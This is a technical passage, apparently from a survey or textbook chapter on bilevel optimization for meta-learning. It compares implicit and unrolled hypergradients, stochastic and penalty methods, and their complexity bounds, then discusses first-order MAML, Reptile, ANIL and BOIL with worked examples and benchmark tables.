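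Few-shot learning avoids this problem because its inner loop is as short in use as it was in training. This includes MAML and the role A methods, which adapt a reward model in a few steps. A role B method that evaluates a reward by one update of an agent, and then trains the agent for thousands more, is closer to the learning-rate experiments. Wu and colleagues did not study rewards, but the same mechanism could favor rewards that improve the agent immediately over rewards that would improve it more in the long run.

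## Hypergradients by implicit differentiation and their guarantees

Unrolling differentiates the training run to find how the fitted parameters respond to $\lambda$. If the inner loop ends at a minimum, implicit differentiation (AID in its approximate form) gets the same information from the fact that the gradient of the inner loss is zero there, so it doesn't need to store the training path. Its convergence theory is well developed but assumes that the inner problem has a single, well-behaved minimum, which is not the case for a fully trained neural network.

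### From a minimum to a linear system

At the inner minimum $w_\lambda$ the gradient is zero, whatever the value of $\lambda$:

$$\nabla_w L_\lambda(w_\lambda) = 0 .$$

When $\lambda$ changes slightly, $w_\lambda$ has to move so that the gradient stays at zero. Differentiating the condition with respect to $\lambda$ gives

$$\nabla^2_w L_\lambda \,\frac{dw_\lambda}{d\lambda} + \nabla^2_{w\lambda} L_\lambda = 0 ,$$

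and solving for the derivative and applying the chain rule gives the hypergradient

$$\nabla f(\lambda) = \nabla_\lambda E - \nabla^2_{\lambda w} L_\lambda \,\big[\nabla^2_w L_\lambda\big]^{-1} \nabla_w E ,$$

with every term evaluated at $w_\lambda$. In the ridge regression with one coefficient, at $\lambda = 1$, the inner loss has second derivative 10 and mixed derivative 3.2, and the outer slope is 0.2. The formula gives $-3.2 \times 0.2/10 = -0.064$, as before.

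For a large model, inverting the Hessian is out of the question. Write $H$ for the Hessian and $b$ for the outer gradient $\nabla_w E$. The formula only needs the vector $v$ that solves $Hv = b$, and iterative solvers can find it with Hessian-vector products alone. Conjugate gradient treats $v$ as the minimizer of $\tfrac12 v^\top H v - b^\top v$ and picks each search direction so that it does not undo earlier progress. The Neumann series is simpler:

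$$v \approx \eta \sum_{k=0}^{Q} (I - \eta H)^k\, b ,$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. Each new term takes one Hessian-vector product, because it is the previous term multiplied by $I - \eta H$.

The difference in speed depends on the condition number $\kappa$, the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. Suppose the curvatures range from 1 to 100, so $\kappa = 100$ and $\eta = 0.01$. In the flattest direction, each term of the Neumann series removes 1% of the remaining error, so reducing the error to 1% of its initial value takes about 460 terms. The standard bound for conjugate gradient guarantees the same reduction within 27 steps, with the error measured in the norm that $H$ defines. In general, the number of steps needed is proportional to $\kappa$ for the Neumann series and to $\sqrt\kappa$ for conjugate gradient.

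The Neumann series also connects AID to unrolling. If the inner loop has already converged, every factor in the unrolled formula is the same matrix $I - \alpha H$, and backpropagating through the last $K$ steps gives exactly the first $K$ terms of the series. AID computes these terms without storing $K$ states.

### What an unfinished inner loop does

In the scalar example used for unrolling, the inner loss is $\tfrac12(w-\lambda)^2$ and the outer loss is $\tfrac12(w-2)^2$. At $\lambda = 1$, three inner steps from $w = 0$ reach $w = 0.875$. The inner loss has Hessian 1 and mixed derivative −1, so the implicit formula reduces to $w - 2$. This equals −1 at the true inner minimum, $w = 1$, and −1.125 at $w = 0.875$.

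All of this error comes from measuring the outer slope at the wrong point. The formula gives the correct response of $w$ to $\lambda$, which is 1 everywhere for this quadratic loss. Unrolling gave −0.984 because its response was too small, which partly offset the same error in the slope. With a non-quadratic loss, evaluating the Hessian and the mixed derivative at the wrong point would also cause error. Stopping the linear solver early would add more.

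The error affects where the outer loop converges. If every inner run restarts from zero and takes three steps, it reaches $0.875\lambda$, and the outer loop converges to $\lambda = 2/0.875 \approx 2.29$ instead of the optimum, 2. With a warm start, $w$ approaches $\lambda$ as $\lambda$ converges, and the outer loop reaches 2 even though no single inner run is long enough to converge.

### Implicit MAML

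Plain MAML's support loss does not contain the starting point $\theta$, so the mixed derivative vanishes and the implicit formula gives zero. With the proximal term $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\|w-\theta\|^2$ that Rajeswaran and colleagues add to the inner loss, the mixed derivative is $-\gamma I$, the Hessian is $\nabla^2 L_S + \gamma I$, and the hypergradient for one task becomes

$$\Big(I + \tfrac{1}{\gamma}\nabla^2 L_S(w)\Big)^{-1} \nabla L_Q(w) .$$

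This multiplies the query gradient by $\gamma/(\gamma + h)$ in a direction of curvature $h$, whereas one-step MAML multiplies it by $1 - \alpha h$. When the curvature is positive, the new factor lies between 0 and 1, so it cannot change sign as MAML's does when a step overshoots. When the curvature is negative, the factor grows without limit as $h$ approaches $-\gamma$. A larger $\gamma$ avoids this but keeps the model closer to its starting point, leaving less room to adapt.

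The procedure runs any optimizer on the penalized support loss, computes the query gradient at the result, and solves the linear system with a few steps of conjugate gradient. Because it never differentiates the optimizer, the inner loop can include a line search or other non-differentiable operations. Rajeswaran and colleagues suggest that reinforcement-learning algorithms could also serve as inner loops, but the formula still requires the result to be close to the minimum of a smooth objective.

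"Meta-Learning with Implicit Gradients" proves that about $\sqrt\kappa \log(1/\epsilon)$ gradient computations are enough for a hypergradient with error $\epsilon$, using at most twice the memory of a single gradient computation. On 20-way, 5-shot Omniglot, unrolled MAML filled the memory of a 12-gigabyte GPU at about 16 steps, while implicit MAML's memory use stayed constant. On a synthetic regression problem with a known hypergradient, two conjugate-gradient steps left a small permanent error, and five removed it.

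| Task | MAML | Implicit MAML, gradient descent | Implicit MAML, Newton-type inner loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omniglot, 5-way 1-shot | 98.7% | 99.16% | 99.50% |
| Omniglot, 5-way 5-shot | 99.9% | 99.67% | 99.74% |
| Omniglot, 20-way 1-shot | 95.8% | 94.46% | 96.18% |
| Omniglot, 20-way 5-shot | 98.9% | 98.69% | 99.14% |
| MiniImagenet, 5-way 1-shot | 48.70% | 48.96% | 49.30% |

The MiniImagenet differences are well within the error margins of about 1.8 points, and other groups had trouble reproducing MAML's 95.8%. So these results support the claim that implicit MAML saves memory without losing accuracy, but they are weak evidence that it learns better starting points. The version with gradient descent took only 10 to 25 inner steps, so it did not test the long adaptation that motivated the method.

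### AID against ITD

Ji and colleagues compared the two approaches in 2021 for problems with a strongly convex inner loss and a possibly nonconvex outer objective. In their results, $\kappa = L/\mu$, where $L$ bounds how fast the gradients of both losses change and $\mu$ is the smallest curvature of the inner loss. The outer loop may stop when the squared length of the hypergradient, $\|\nabla f(\lambda)\|^2$, is at most the accuracy $\epsilon$. The table omits constants.

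| | AID | ITD |
|---|---|---|
| Outer steps | $\kappa^3/\epsilon$ | $\kappa^3/\epsilon$ |
| Inner gradient steps per outer step | $\kappa$ | $\kappa \log(1/\epsilon)$ |
| Hessian-vector products per outer step | $\sqrt\kappa$ | $\kappa\log(1/\epsilon)$ |
| Hessian-vector products in total | $\kappa^{3.5}/\epsilon$ | $\kappa^4\log(1/\epsilon)/\epsilon$ |
| Products with the mixed derivative in total | $\kappa^3/\epsilon$ | $\kappa^4 \log(1/\epsilon)/\epsilon$ |

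The outer objective can have curvature of order $\kappa^3$, so a safe outer step is about $1/\kappa^3$, and this sets the number of outer steps for both methods. At each outer step, AID solves its linear system with $\sqrt\kappa$ conjugate-gradient steps and multiplies by the mixed derivative once. ITD multiplies by both the Hessian and the mixed derivative at every inner step it backpropagates through. At $\kappa = 100$, AID's bounds are lower by a factor of 10 in Hessian-vector products and 100 in mixed products, ignoring the logarithmic factor. These are worst-case upper bounds, so they do not prove that AID is faster on any particular problem.

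AID needs warm starts for both $w$ and $v$ to keep the number of inner steps constant. In a 2018 analysis without warm starts, the inner loop had to grow longer as the outer loop progressed, and the total was $\kappa^5\epsilon^{-5/4}$ inner gradients, compared with $\kappa^4/\epsilon$ for AID with warm starts. With a warm start, the error left after one outer step carries over to the next, where further inner steps shrink it. This suits hyperparameter tuning, which solves almost the same inner problem repeatedly, better than few-shot learning, where a newly sampled task has no previous solution to start from.

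The meta-learning experiments used 5-way, 5-shot tasks from MiniImagenet and FC100, another image benchmark, with ten random seeds. The outer variable was all the layers except the last. AID with a constant number of inner steps converged faster than AID with a growing number, and reached higher test accuracy than MAML and ANIL ("almost no inner loop", a version of MAML that adapts only the last layer). But AID was only slightly faster than ITD, a much smaller difference than the factors in the bounds. With longer inner loops, ITD still trained smoothly, while ANIL's accuracy dropped suddenly on MiniImagenet after 10-step loops and its training diverged on FC100 with 20-step loops.

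### Sampling the inverse Hessian

With a large dataset, both levels have to work from random batches. Inverting a Hessian sampled this way gives a biased estimate of the inverse, and averaging over many batches does not remove the bias. For example, if a curvature estimate is equally often 1 and 3, its average is 2, but the average of its inverse is 0.67 instead of 0.5.

The stocBiO algorithm of Ji and colleagues uses the Neumann series to avoid this bias. Each outer step has four parts:

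1. Take a fixed number of SGD steps on the inner loss, starting from the previous $w$.
2. Compute the outer gradient $b$ on a fresh batch, and set $r = b$ and $v = \eta b$.
3. Repeat $Q$ times: draw a new batch, replace $r$ by $r - \eta H r$ with that batch's Hessian, and add $\eta r$ to $v$.
4. Multiply $v$ by a sampled mixed derivative, subtract the result from the direct gradient $\nabla_\lambda E$, and update $\lambda$.

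The batches in part 3 are independent, so the average of a product of sampled factors equals the product of their averages. The only remaining bias comes from ending the series early, which shrinks like $(1-\eta\mu)^Q$. The batch sizes shrink exponentially over the $Q$ repetitions, and the first batch needs to be the largest because its error enters every later term.

In total, stocBiO needs on the order of $\kappa^9\epsilon^{-2}$ samples of the inner gradient, whereas an earlier single-sample method needed $\kappa^9\epsilon^{-3}$. Ji and colleagues tested stocBiO on cleaning mislabelled handwritten digits, with a penalized linear classifier in the inner loop. Its training and test losses fell faster than those of all the other methods, and its advantage was larger when fewer labels were wrong. On the 20 Newsgroups texts, stocBiO was again the fastest and also the most accurate. Ji and colleagues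 left two single-sample methods out of that comparison because they converged so slowly.

### Whether the inner loops are worth running

One way to reduce the computation per outer step is to take a single inner step and rely on warm starts for the remaining progress on the inner problem. In *Will Bilevel Optimizers Benefit from Loops*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2022) derived the total computational complexity of AID with short and long loops for both of its subproblems. They used plain gradient descent for the linear system, so the best exponent is 4 instead of 3.5.

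| Inner steps | Steps on the linear system | Products with second derivatives | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| about $\kappa$ | about $\kappa$ | $\kappa^4/\epsilon$ | $\kappa^4/\epsilon$ |
| about $\kappa$ | constant | $\kappa^4/\epsilon$ | $\kappa^5/\epsilon$ |
| 1 | about $\kappa$ | $\kappa^6/\epsilon$ | $\kappa^5/\epsilon$ |
| 1 | constant | $\kappa^6/\epsilon$ | $\kappa^6/\epsilon$ |

A long inner loop saves work overall because a more accurate $w$ allows larger steps elsewhere. Taking more steps on the linear system reduces only the number of gradient evaluations, but in deep learning the products with second derivatives usually take most of the time. In an experiment that tuned a regularization strength on handwritten digits, 20 inner steps worked much better than one, while one step on the linear system worked about as well as 20.

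For ITD a short loop is a more serious problem. Ji and colleagues construct cases in which ITD with a fixed number of steps $T$ never gets below

$$\|\nabla f(\lambda)\|^2 \approx \frac{L^2M^2}{\mu^2}(1-\alpha\mu)^{2T} ,$$

where $M$ limits the outer gradient in $w$. More outer steps and warm starts do not help. Adding $\tfrac12\lambda^2$ to the outer loss of the scalar example shows the reason. The optimum is $\lambda = 1$. With a warm start $w$ reaches $\lambda$, but three unrolled steps still put the response of $w$ at 0.875 instead of 1, and the outer loop settles at 0.933. AID with a warm start for $v$ reaches 1. In an experiment with a learned linear representation, the validation loss levelled off at 0.04 with one inner step and at 0.004 with 20. The permanent error can still be small if the inner solution hardly responds to $\lambda$, which the paper reports for some deep-learning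 problems.

### Convergence of multi-step MAML

That lower bound measures ITD against the exact inner minimum, which is the wrong standard for MAML. Ji's (2021) dissertation, *Bilevel Optimization for Machine Learning*, distinguishes problem-based bilevel programs, where the inner result is a minimizer, from algorithm-based ones, where it is the output of a fixed number of steps. MAML is algorithm-based, so its unrolled hypergradient is exact for the objective it optimizes, and the inner loss does not have to be convex.

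The difficulty is that the objective becomes more sharply curved as the number of inner steps grows. One inner step can increase the distance between two nearby starting points by a factor of up to $1+\alpha L$, where $L$ limits the curvature of the task losses. After $T$ steps the factor is $(1+\alpha L)^T$, and its square multiplies the curvature of the outer loss. The proof in *Theoretical Convergence of Multi-Step Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* keeps this square below 2, which requires

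$$\alpha < \frac{2^{1/(2T)} - 1}{L} .$$

The limit on $\alpha$ is $0.41/L$ for $T = 1$, $0.072/L$ for five steps, and $0.035/L$ for ten. The product $\alpha T$ therefore stays near $0.35/L$ for long loops, so adding steps makes each one smaller without increasing the total adaptation allowed. With five steps of size 0.01, the condition covers losses with curvature up to about 7. The paper uses this to explain why image classifiers, whose losses often have small curvature, can use larger inner steps than some reinforcement-learning problems.

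With $\alpha = 1/(8TL)$, MAML reaches a hypergradient of length (not squared length) at most $\epsilon$ in about $1/\epsilon^2$ outer steps, and the computation per outer step grows only linearly with $T$. Each outer step needs about $1/\epsilon^2$ tasks, because the average over a few tasks is too noisy. The theorem also adjusts the outer step size to how large the tasks' gradients are, but in the paper's experiments the gradients stayed bounded and a constant step size was enough.

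Ji proves that taking more inner-loop steps in ANIL speeds up the outer loop's convergence if the inner loss is strongly convex and slows it down if the inner loss is nonconvex.

### Where strong convexity holds

Apart from the results on MAML and ANIL, all these rates assume strong convexity. The assumption is reasonable when the inner loop trains only a linear last layer, as in hyper-representation, and a penalty on its weights supplies the minimum curvature $\mu$. With a penalty, it also holds for the reward models of Cai and colleagues, because a user's reward is a weighted sum of fixed scores and the Bradley–Terry loss is convex in the weights. However, a weak penalty gives a large $\kappa$, and the factor $\kappa^{3.5}$ is already ten million at $\kappa = 100$, so the bounds are useful for comparing methods but not for predicting running times.

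Training a second layer is enough to violate the assumption. The model $\hat y = abx$ from the earlier example has loss $\tfrac12(ab-s)^2$ when fitted to a line of slope $s$. Every pair with $ab = s$ is a minimum, and the Hessian has a zero eigenvalue at each of these minima, so it is not invertible. A penalty on the weights still leaves at least two equally good minima, $(a,b)$ and $(-a,-b)$, unless it is so strong that the minimum is at $a=b=0$.

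A proximal term makes the inner loss strongly convex if $\gamma$ exceeds the magnitude of the support loss's most negative curvature. But in this model, at $a = b = t$, the curvature in the direction that raises $a$ and lowers $b$ is $s - t^2$, which has no lower bound. No single $\gamma$ therefore works everywhere, although one can work in a bounded region around the starting point. Implicit MAML's good results with four-layer networks suggest that local behaviour may be enough in practice, but this does not follow from the theorem.

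*Geometric and computational hardness of bilevel programming* (2024) explains that strong convexity helps so much because it makes the inner problem act like a well-behaved equality constraint, but that in many real meta-learning and tuning problems the inner loss is nonconvex and sometimes not even smooth. Plain convexity is not enough, because the inner minimum can jump, as it did earlier with the inner loss $\lambda w$. *On Finding Small Hyper-Gradients in Bilevel Optimization* (2023) combines that inner loss, for $w$ between 0 and 1, with the outer loss $\lambda^2 + w^2$. The outer objective is then $\lambda^2$ for positive $\lambda$ and $\lambda^2 + 1$ for negative $\lambda$, so its best value lies exactly at the jump, where it has no gradient. A smooth-enough substitute for the constraint on $w$ produces a similar failure. The paper also shows that even when a stationary point exists,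 a standard gradient method may be unable to find it in finite time.

Some analyses make intermediate assumptions, such as the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, under which a small gradient guarantees a nearly minimal loss even if there are many minima. *Bilevel Optimization with Lower-Level Uniform Convexity* also makes an intermediate assumption, which allows losses that may be flatter at the minimum than a quadratic. For example, $\tfrac14 w^4 - \lambda w$ has the unique minimizer $w = \lambda^{1/3}$, but at $\lambda = 0$ the curvature at the minimizer is zero and the derivative of the minimizer with respect to $\lambda$ is infinite.

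### Avoiding second derivatives with a penalty

Penalty methods address the computational burden by using only ordinary gradients. They replace the requirement that $w$ minimize the inner loss with a charge for failing to do so:

$$\min_{\lambda, w}\; E(w,\lambda) + \omega\,\big[L_\lambda(w) - \min_u L_\lambda(u)\big] ,$$

where $\omega$ is a large number. Let $\tilde w$ minimize this expression for a given $\lambda$. Since $\tilde w$ is a minimizer, a small change in it has no first-order effect on the value, and the gradient in $\lambda$ is

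$$\nabla_\lambda E(\tilde w, \lambda) + \omega\,\big[\nabla_\lambda L_\lambda(\tilde w) - \nabla_\lambda L_\lambda(w_\lambda)\big] .$$

This is the implicit formula in another form. The outer loss shifts $\tilde w$ from $w_\lambda$ by about $-v/\omega$, where $v$ solves the same linear system. The difference between the two gradients, multiplied by $\omega$, approximates the mixed derivative times $-v$. In the scalar example at $\lambda = 1$, $\tilde w$ is $(2+\omega)/(1+\omega)$ and the estimate is $-\omega/(1+\omega)$, which is −0.909 for $\omega = 10$ and −0.990 for $\omega = 100$. The exact value is −1.

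The error falls like $1/\omega$, but a large $\omega$ magnifies any inaccuracy in the two inner solutions. With $\omega = 100$, an error of 0.01 in the gap between them changes the estimate by 1, as much as the hypergradient itself. Sampling noise makes this worse, so most stochastic penalty methods have needed long inner loops or very large batches to reach the best known rates.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) remove both requirements in *A Single-Loop, Constant-Batch First-Order Penalty Method for Stochastic Bilevel Optimization*. Their method, SICO, takes one stochastic step for each inner solution per outer step. It then moves the estimate of $w_\lambda$ back, if necessary, to within a distance of order $1/\omega$ of the estimate of $\tilde w$, because the exact solutions are that close together. This controls the gap between the estimates, which $\omega$ magnifies. A moving average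 smooths the outer gradient. To reach a hypergradient of length $\epsilon$, SICO needs about $\kappa^{11}\epsilon^{-6}$ samples, while earlier single-loop methods with small batches needed $\epsilon^{-7}$. If the sampled inner gradients also vary smoothly on average, the number falls to $\kappa^9\epsilon^{-4}$.

The rate for stocBiO is $\kappa^9\epsilon^{-2}$, where $\epsilon$ bounds the squared norm of the hypergradient. If $\epsilon$ bounds the norm itself, as it does for SICO, both methods have a rate of $\kappa^9\epsilon^{-4}$. SICO now achieves this order with only first derivatives and under comparable assumptions, though stocBiO assumes smoothness for every sample, which is stronger than smoothness on average. The definitions of $\kappa$ differ slightly, and SICO still requires a strongly convex inner loss.

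### How much faster the methods could get

Chen, Ji and Zhang (2025), in *On the Condition Number Dependency in Bilevel Optimization*, derive limits that apply to any method using gradients or Hessian-vector products. Their examples link the variables in a chain, so that each gradient reveals only the next link. A chain of inner variables separates any two outer variables, and an algorithm has to work through it before making further progress on the outer problem. Because the inner losses are quadratic, the difference between two gradients gives a Hessian-vector product exactly, so access to second derivatives does not help a method avoid these limits.

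Without sampling noise, and with $\epsilon$ again limiting the length of the hypergradient, the results are:

| Problem | Best known method | Lower limit for any such method |
|---|---|---|
| Bilevel, strongly convex inner loss | $\kappa^{3.5}\epsilon^{-2}$ | $\kappa^{2.5}\epsilon^{-2}$ |
| Bilevel, quadratic inner loss | $\kappa^{2.5}\epsilon^{-2}$ | $\kappa^{2.5}\epsilon^{-2}$ |
| Minimax, where the inner loss is the negative of the outer one | $\kappa^{0.5}\epsilon^{-2}$ | $\kappa^{0.5}\epsilon^{-2}$ |

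The table leaves out logarithmic factors, and the 3.5 in the first row applies to a somewhat larger condition number that also includes the other smoothness constants. The best methods with Hessian-vector products and the best penalty methods share these upper bounds. The bounds are essentially optimal for quadratic inner losses, but for other strongly convex inner losses there is still a gap of about a factor of $\kappa$ between the upper and lower bounds.

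Part of the difficulty of bilevel optimization is inherent in the problem, since at $\kappa = 100$ the complexity lower bound is 10,000 times higher than for minimax problems of the same accuracy. Sampling noise greatly widens the gap between the lower bounds and what current algorithms achieve. The lower bounds are then $\kappa^4\epsilon^{-4}$ with Hessian-vector products and $\kappa^{4.5}\epsilon^{-4}$ with gradients alone, well below the complexities of stocBiO and SICO.

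## Whether the second-order terms are needed

Two experiments on MiniImagenet seem to support opposite conclusions about the second-order terms. Finn and colleagues dropped the second derivatives from MAML's hypergradient and lost almost no accuracy. But Franceschi and colleagues lost more than six points of accuracy when they ignored the inner training dynamics in hyper-representation, their method, which trains only a last layer for each task.

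| 5-way MiniImagenet | Full hypergradient | Shortened hypergradient |
|---|---|---|
| MAML, one example per class | 48.70% | 48.07% |
| MAML, five examples per class | 63.11% | 63.15% |
| Hyper-representation, one example per class | 47.51% | 41.12% |

Both differences for MAML are well within the error margins, and the first-order version made network computation about 33% faster.

### What each shortcut leaves out

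Both shortcuts follow from deleting the second derivatives in the multi-step formula. The inner variable's response to the outer one follows the recursion $Z_t = A_t Z_{t-1} + B_t$. Without second derivatives, $A_t = I$ and $B_t = 0$, so $Z_T = Z_0$ and the response keeps its initial value throughout training.

In MAML the outer variable is the starting point, so $Z_0 = I$. First-order MAML therefore assumes that shifting the starting point shifts the adapted parameters by the same amount. In hyper-representation the task's classifier starts at zero whatever the shared layers are, so $Z_0 = 0$. The shortened hypergradient still includes the shared layers' effect on how the query images are represented, but it treats the classifier as fixed, so it leaves out how better features would improve the classifier's training.

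Dropping the second-order terms can halve the derivative, as in this example with one shared weight $\lambda$. Let the prediction be $w\lambda x$, with $w$ starting at zero, and let the support and query sets both contain the point $x = y = 1$. One inner step gives $w' = \alpha\lambda$, so the query prediction is $\alpha\lambda^2$ and its derivative in $\lambda$ is $2\alpha\lambda$. With $w'$ held fixed, the derivative is $\alpha\lambda$.

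The contrast with MAML is weaker than it looks, because MAML's early layers also affect how its last layer trains, and the identity matrix omits that effect too. MAML differs in having a learned start for the last layer and early layers that adapt to each task. The two experiments don't show which of these differences protects it.

Finn and colleagues suggest that networks with ReLU activations are locally almost linear, so their second derivatives may be close to zero. This can only be part of the explanation, because such a network is nearly linear in its input but not in its weights. For example, the model $\hat y = abx$ has no activation function, but its output still has a nonzero mixed second derivative in $a$ and $b$.

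Franceschi and colleagues also ran both versions without a separate query set. The full hypergradient scored 29.63% and the shortened one scored 38.80%, so an accurate hypergradient is no advantage when memorization lowers the outer loss.

### What first-order MAML optimizes

In the earlier example of two quadratic tasks, with $(a, c) = (1, 0)$ and $(4, 3)$ and $\alpha = 0.2$, the query gradient after one step is $a(1-\alpha a)(\theta - c)$. First-order MAML therefore weights each task by $a(1-\alpha a)$, whereas full MAML weights it by $a(1-\alpha a)^2$. The first-order weight is 0.8 for both tasks, so $\theta$ settles halfway between their solutions, at 1.5. The total loss after adaptation is 0.90, compared with 1.872 for joint training and 0.576 for full MAML. First-order MAML thus achieves three quarters of full MAML's improvement over joint training without computing any second derivatives.

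Nichol and colleagues explain how this is possible. Take two batches of data from one task, and let $g_1, g_2$ and $H_1, H_2$ be their gradients and Hessians at the starting point. The model adapts on the first batch and is judged on the second. To first order in $\alpha$, the two outer gradients are

$$\text{MAML: } g_2 - \alpha H_2 g_1 - \alpha H_1 g_2, \qquad \text{first-order MAML: } g_2 - \alpha H_2 g_1 .$$

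The term $-\alpha H_2 g_1$ appears in both the MAML and first-order MAML gradients because both methods evaluate the query gradient at the adapted parameters. Only $-\alpha H_1 g_2$ comes from differentiating the inner step. If the batches are independent draws from the same task, $H_2 g_1$ and $H_1 g_2$ have the same average, half the average gradient of the inner product $g_1 \cdot g_2$. Both terms therefore move the parameters towards greater agreement between the two batches' gradients, and first-order MAML keeps half of this effect on average.

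Nichol and colleagues used the same expansion to analyse Reptile, an even simpler method that they introduced. Each outer step of Reptile does three things:

1. Draw a task.
2. Train on it for $k$ steps of SGD or a similar optimizer, from $\theta$ to $w_k$.
3. Move the start part of the way to the result, $\theta \leftarrow \theta + \epsilon\,(w_k - \theta)$.

Reptile needs no query set and does not differentiate through the inner loop. With one inner step ($k = 1$), it is joint training. With $k = 2$, its update is the sum of the gradients from the two steps, $g_1 + (g_2 - \alpha H_2 g_1)$, and the second gradient again contains the useful term, $-\alpha H_2 g_1$.

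The table gives the average coefficients of the plain gradient and of the agreement term, $H_2 g_1$, with two batches per task. The last column gives the exact starting point for the two quadratic tasks.

| Method | Plain gradient | Agreement term | Starting point θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 1 | 0 | 2.4 |
| Reptile, two steps | 2 | $-\alpha$ | 2.18 |
| First-order MAML | 1 | $-\alpha$ | 1.5 |
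| MAML | 1 | $-2\alpha$ | 0.6 |

The more weight a method gives to agreement relative to the plain gradient, the further it moves from the joint solution. With $k$ batches, the ratio of the two weights is $2(k-1)\alpha$ for MAML, half that for first-order MAML and a quarter of the MAML value for Reptile. The expansion holds only when adaptation is small. In the example, it is exact for Reptile and first-order MAML, but it omits an $\alpha^2$ term for MAML. Without that term, the steep task would get a negative weight.

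Long inner loops need a different explanation. As $k$ grows, Reptile's starting point in the example moves from 2.18 to 1.79 with five inner steps and 1.59 with ten, approaching 1.5. Nichol and colleagues argue informally that Reptile looks for a point close to every task's set of solutions, which here is the midpoint.

Their experiments on 5-way, 5-shot Omniglot fit the expansion. Updating with the first gradient alone, which amounts to joint training, worked badly. Two-step Reptile did noticeably worse than two-step first-order MAML, and every method improved with more batches.

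In hyper-representation, the expansion predicts that for small amounts of adaptation the shortcut halves the average hypergradient without changing its direction, as in the one-weight model. A larger outer step would correct that. But the classifier takes five steps from zero, so the six-point loss probably comes from effects the expansion leaves out rather than from the step size.

### Where the shortcut costs accuracy

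First-order MAML converges to the wrong point, and no number of additional tasks or outer steps will remove the error. In the example, the true hypergradient at $\theta = 1.5$ is 0.72. *A New First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithm with Convergence Guarantees* (2024) calls first-order MAML's bias irreducible, citing Fallah and colleagues, and says that Reptile's bias is unclear in general. A smaller inner step reduces the error but also leaves less adaptation to optimize for.

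On the image benchmarks the damage depends on the task. The scores below all include transduction through batch normalization.

| Task | MAML | First-order MAML | Reptile |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniImagenet, 5-way 1-shot | 48.70% | 48.07% | 49.97% |
| MiniImagenet, 5-way 5-shot | 63.11% | 63.15% | 65.99% |
| Omniglot, 5-way 1-shot | 98.7% | 98.3% | 97.68% |
| Omniglot, 5-way 5-shot | 99.9% | 99.2% | 99.48% |
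| Omniglot, 20-way 1-shot | 95.8% | 89.4% | 89.43% |
| Omniglot, 20-way 5-shot | 98.9% | 97.9% | 97.12% |

The 6.4-point drop in accuracy on 20-way, 1-shot Omniglot is the clearest evidence against omitting the second-order terms. It may overstate the difference, because Antoniou and colleagues reached only 91.27% with full MAML on this task, and because the first-order runs reused hyperparameters chosen for the full method.

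First-order MAML also depends on fresh data for its last gradient. Nichol and colleagues tried taking that gradient from the same pool of examples as the inner steps. Accuracy did not fall until the fifth inner step, when the final batch began to overlap with earlier ones, and no outer step size restored it. This is probably because the model has already fitted those examples, so their gradient contains little information. Reptile and first-order MAML with a separate query set did not have this problem.

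There is less evidence from reinforcement learning, and it is mostly unfavorable to first-order methods. Nichol and colleagues report negative results for Reptile there, with joint training a strong baseline. *Towards Omni-generalizable Neural Methods for Vehicle Routing Problems* (2023), which studies networks that plan delivery routes, found that Reptile approximated the direction of the second-order derivative poorly when training used reinforcement learning and the Adam optimizer.

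### Whether MAML adapts its features at all

If adaptation hardly changes most layers, the second-order derivatives through them should matter little. *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?* (Raghu et al., 2019) trained networks with ordinary MAML and then froze layers during adaptation to new MiniImagenet tasks. With all four convolutional layers frozen, so that only the last layer could adapt, accuracy fell from 46.9% to 46.3% with one example per class and from 63.1% to 61.0% with five. The paper also compared each layer's outputs before and after normal adaptation, on a scale where 1 means identical. The convolutional layers scored above 0.9 and the last layer below 0.5. The last layer has to change because each task assigns its classes to the outputs in an arbitrary order.

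ANIL freezes the same layers in the inner loop during training as well, and the outer loop still trains them.

| Task | MAML | ANIL |
|---|---|---|
| Omniglot, 20-way 1-shot | 93.7% | 96.2% |
| Omniglot, 20-way 5-shot | 96.4% | 98.0% |
| MiniImagenet, 5-way 1-shot | 46.9% | 46.7% |
| MiniImagenet, 5-way 5-shot | 63.1% | 61.5% |
| Cheetah, running direction (return) | 170.4 | 363.2 |
| Cheetah, running speed (return) | −139.0 | −120.9 |
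| Point navigation (return) | −20.3 | −20.1 |

The large gap on the cheetah direction task is weak evidence about ANIL, because Finn and colleagues' own MAML reached 293.2 after one step and results in this domain vary a lot between runs.

Raghu and colleagues then removed the last layer at test time and classified each query image by its similarity to the support images. Accuracy on MiniImagenet was 48.0% and 62.2%, as good as ANIL with its last layer. But when they left the last layer out of training too, accuracy fell to 38.3% and 43.0%. So on this benchmark the inner loop helps mainly by shaping the features during training, and it is almost unnecessary when the model is given a new task.

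ANIL keeps the second derivatives that pass through the last layer, including the effect of the features on that layer's training, so it does not show that second derivatives are unnecessary. Removing them would produce something close to Franceschi and colleagues' shortened hypergradient, apart from the learned start for the last layer. ANIL saves time even with these terms. One training iteration on a 1-shot task took 0.15 seconds with MAML, 0.089 with first-order MAML and 0.084 with ANIL, and adapting to a new task was about four times as fast with ANIL as with either. For classification tasks like these, keeping the second-order terms for the last layer looks better than dropping them everywhere.

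Two replies dispute how far feature reuse extends. *BOIL* (Oh, Yoo and colleagues, 2020) does the opposite of ANIL by freezing the last layer in the inner loop, so the features have to move towards fixed class directions. The table gives accuracy with five examples per class.

| Training data → test data | MAML | ANIL | BOIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniImagenet → MiniImagenet | 61.75% | 63.04% | 66.45% |
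| Car models → car models | 53.23% | 61.95% | 75.18% |
| Bird species → bird species | 69.66% | 70.93% | 75.96% |
| Car models → MiniImagenet | 30.64% | 35.38% | 44.51% |

BOIL gained most on fine distinctions and on test images unlike the training ones, where ready-made features are least likely to fit. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that their settings suited BOIL better than the other methods, though they say BOIL also did better when each method had its own best settings. The results show that a network can usefully adapt its features, which is consistent with the finding that plain MAML mostly leaves its features unchanged.

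Miranda, Wang and Koyejo (2021), in *Does MAML Only Work via Feature Re-use?*, tested MAML on regression problems generated from random networks whose early layers varied more between tasks than the last layer did. On a scale where 0 means no change, MAML's features changed during adaptation by about 0.1 on MiniImagenet, by more than 0.12 on each of the more than sixteen synthetic benchmarks, and by 0.44 on an unlimited supply of sine waves. How much MAML reuses features therefore depends partly on the benchmark. However, raising the number of inner steps from 1 to 32 changed neither the features nor the error much further, and a change in features doesn't by itself show that accuracy depends on that change.

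### Plain pretraining as a rival

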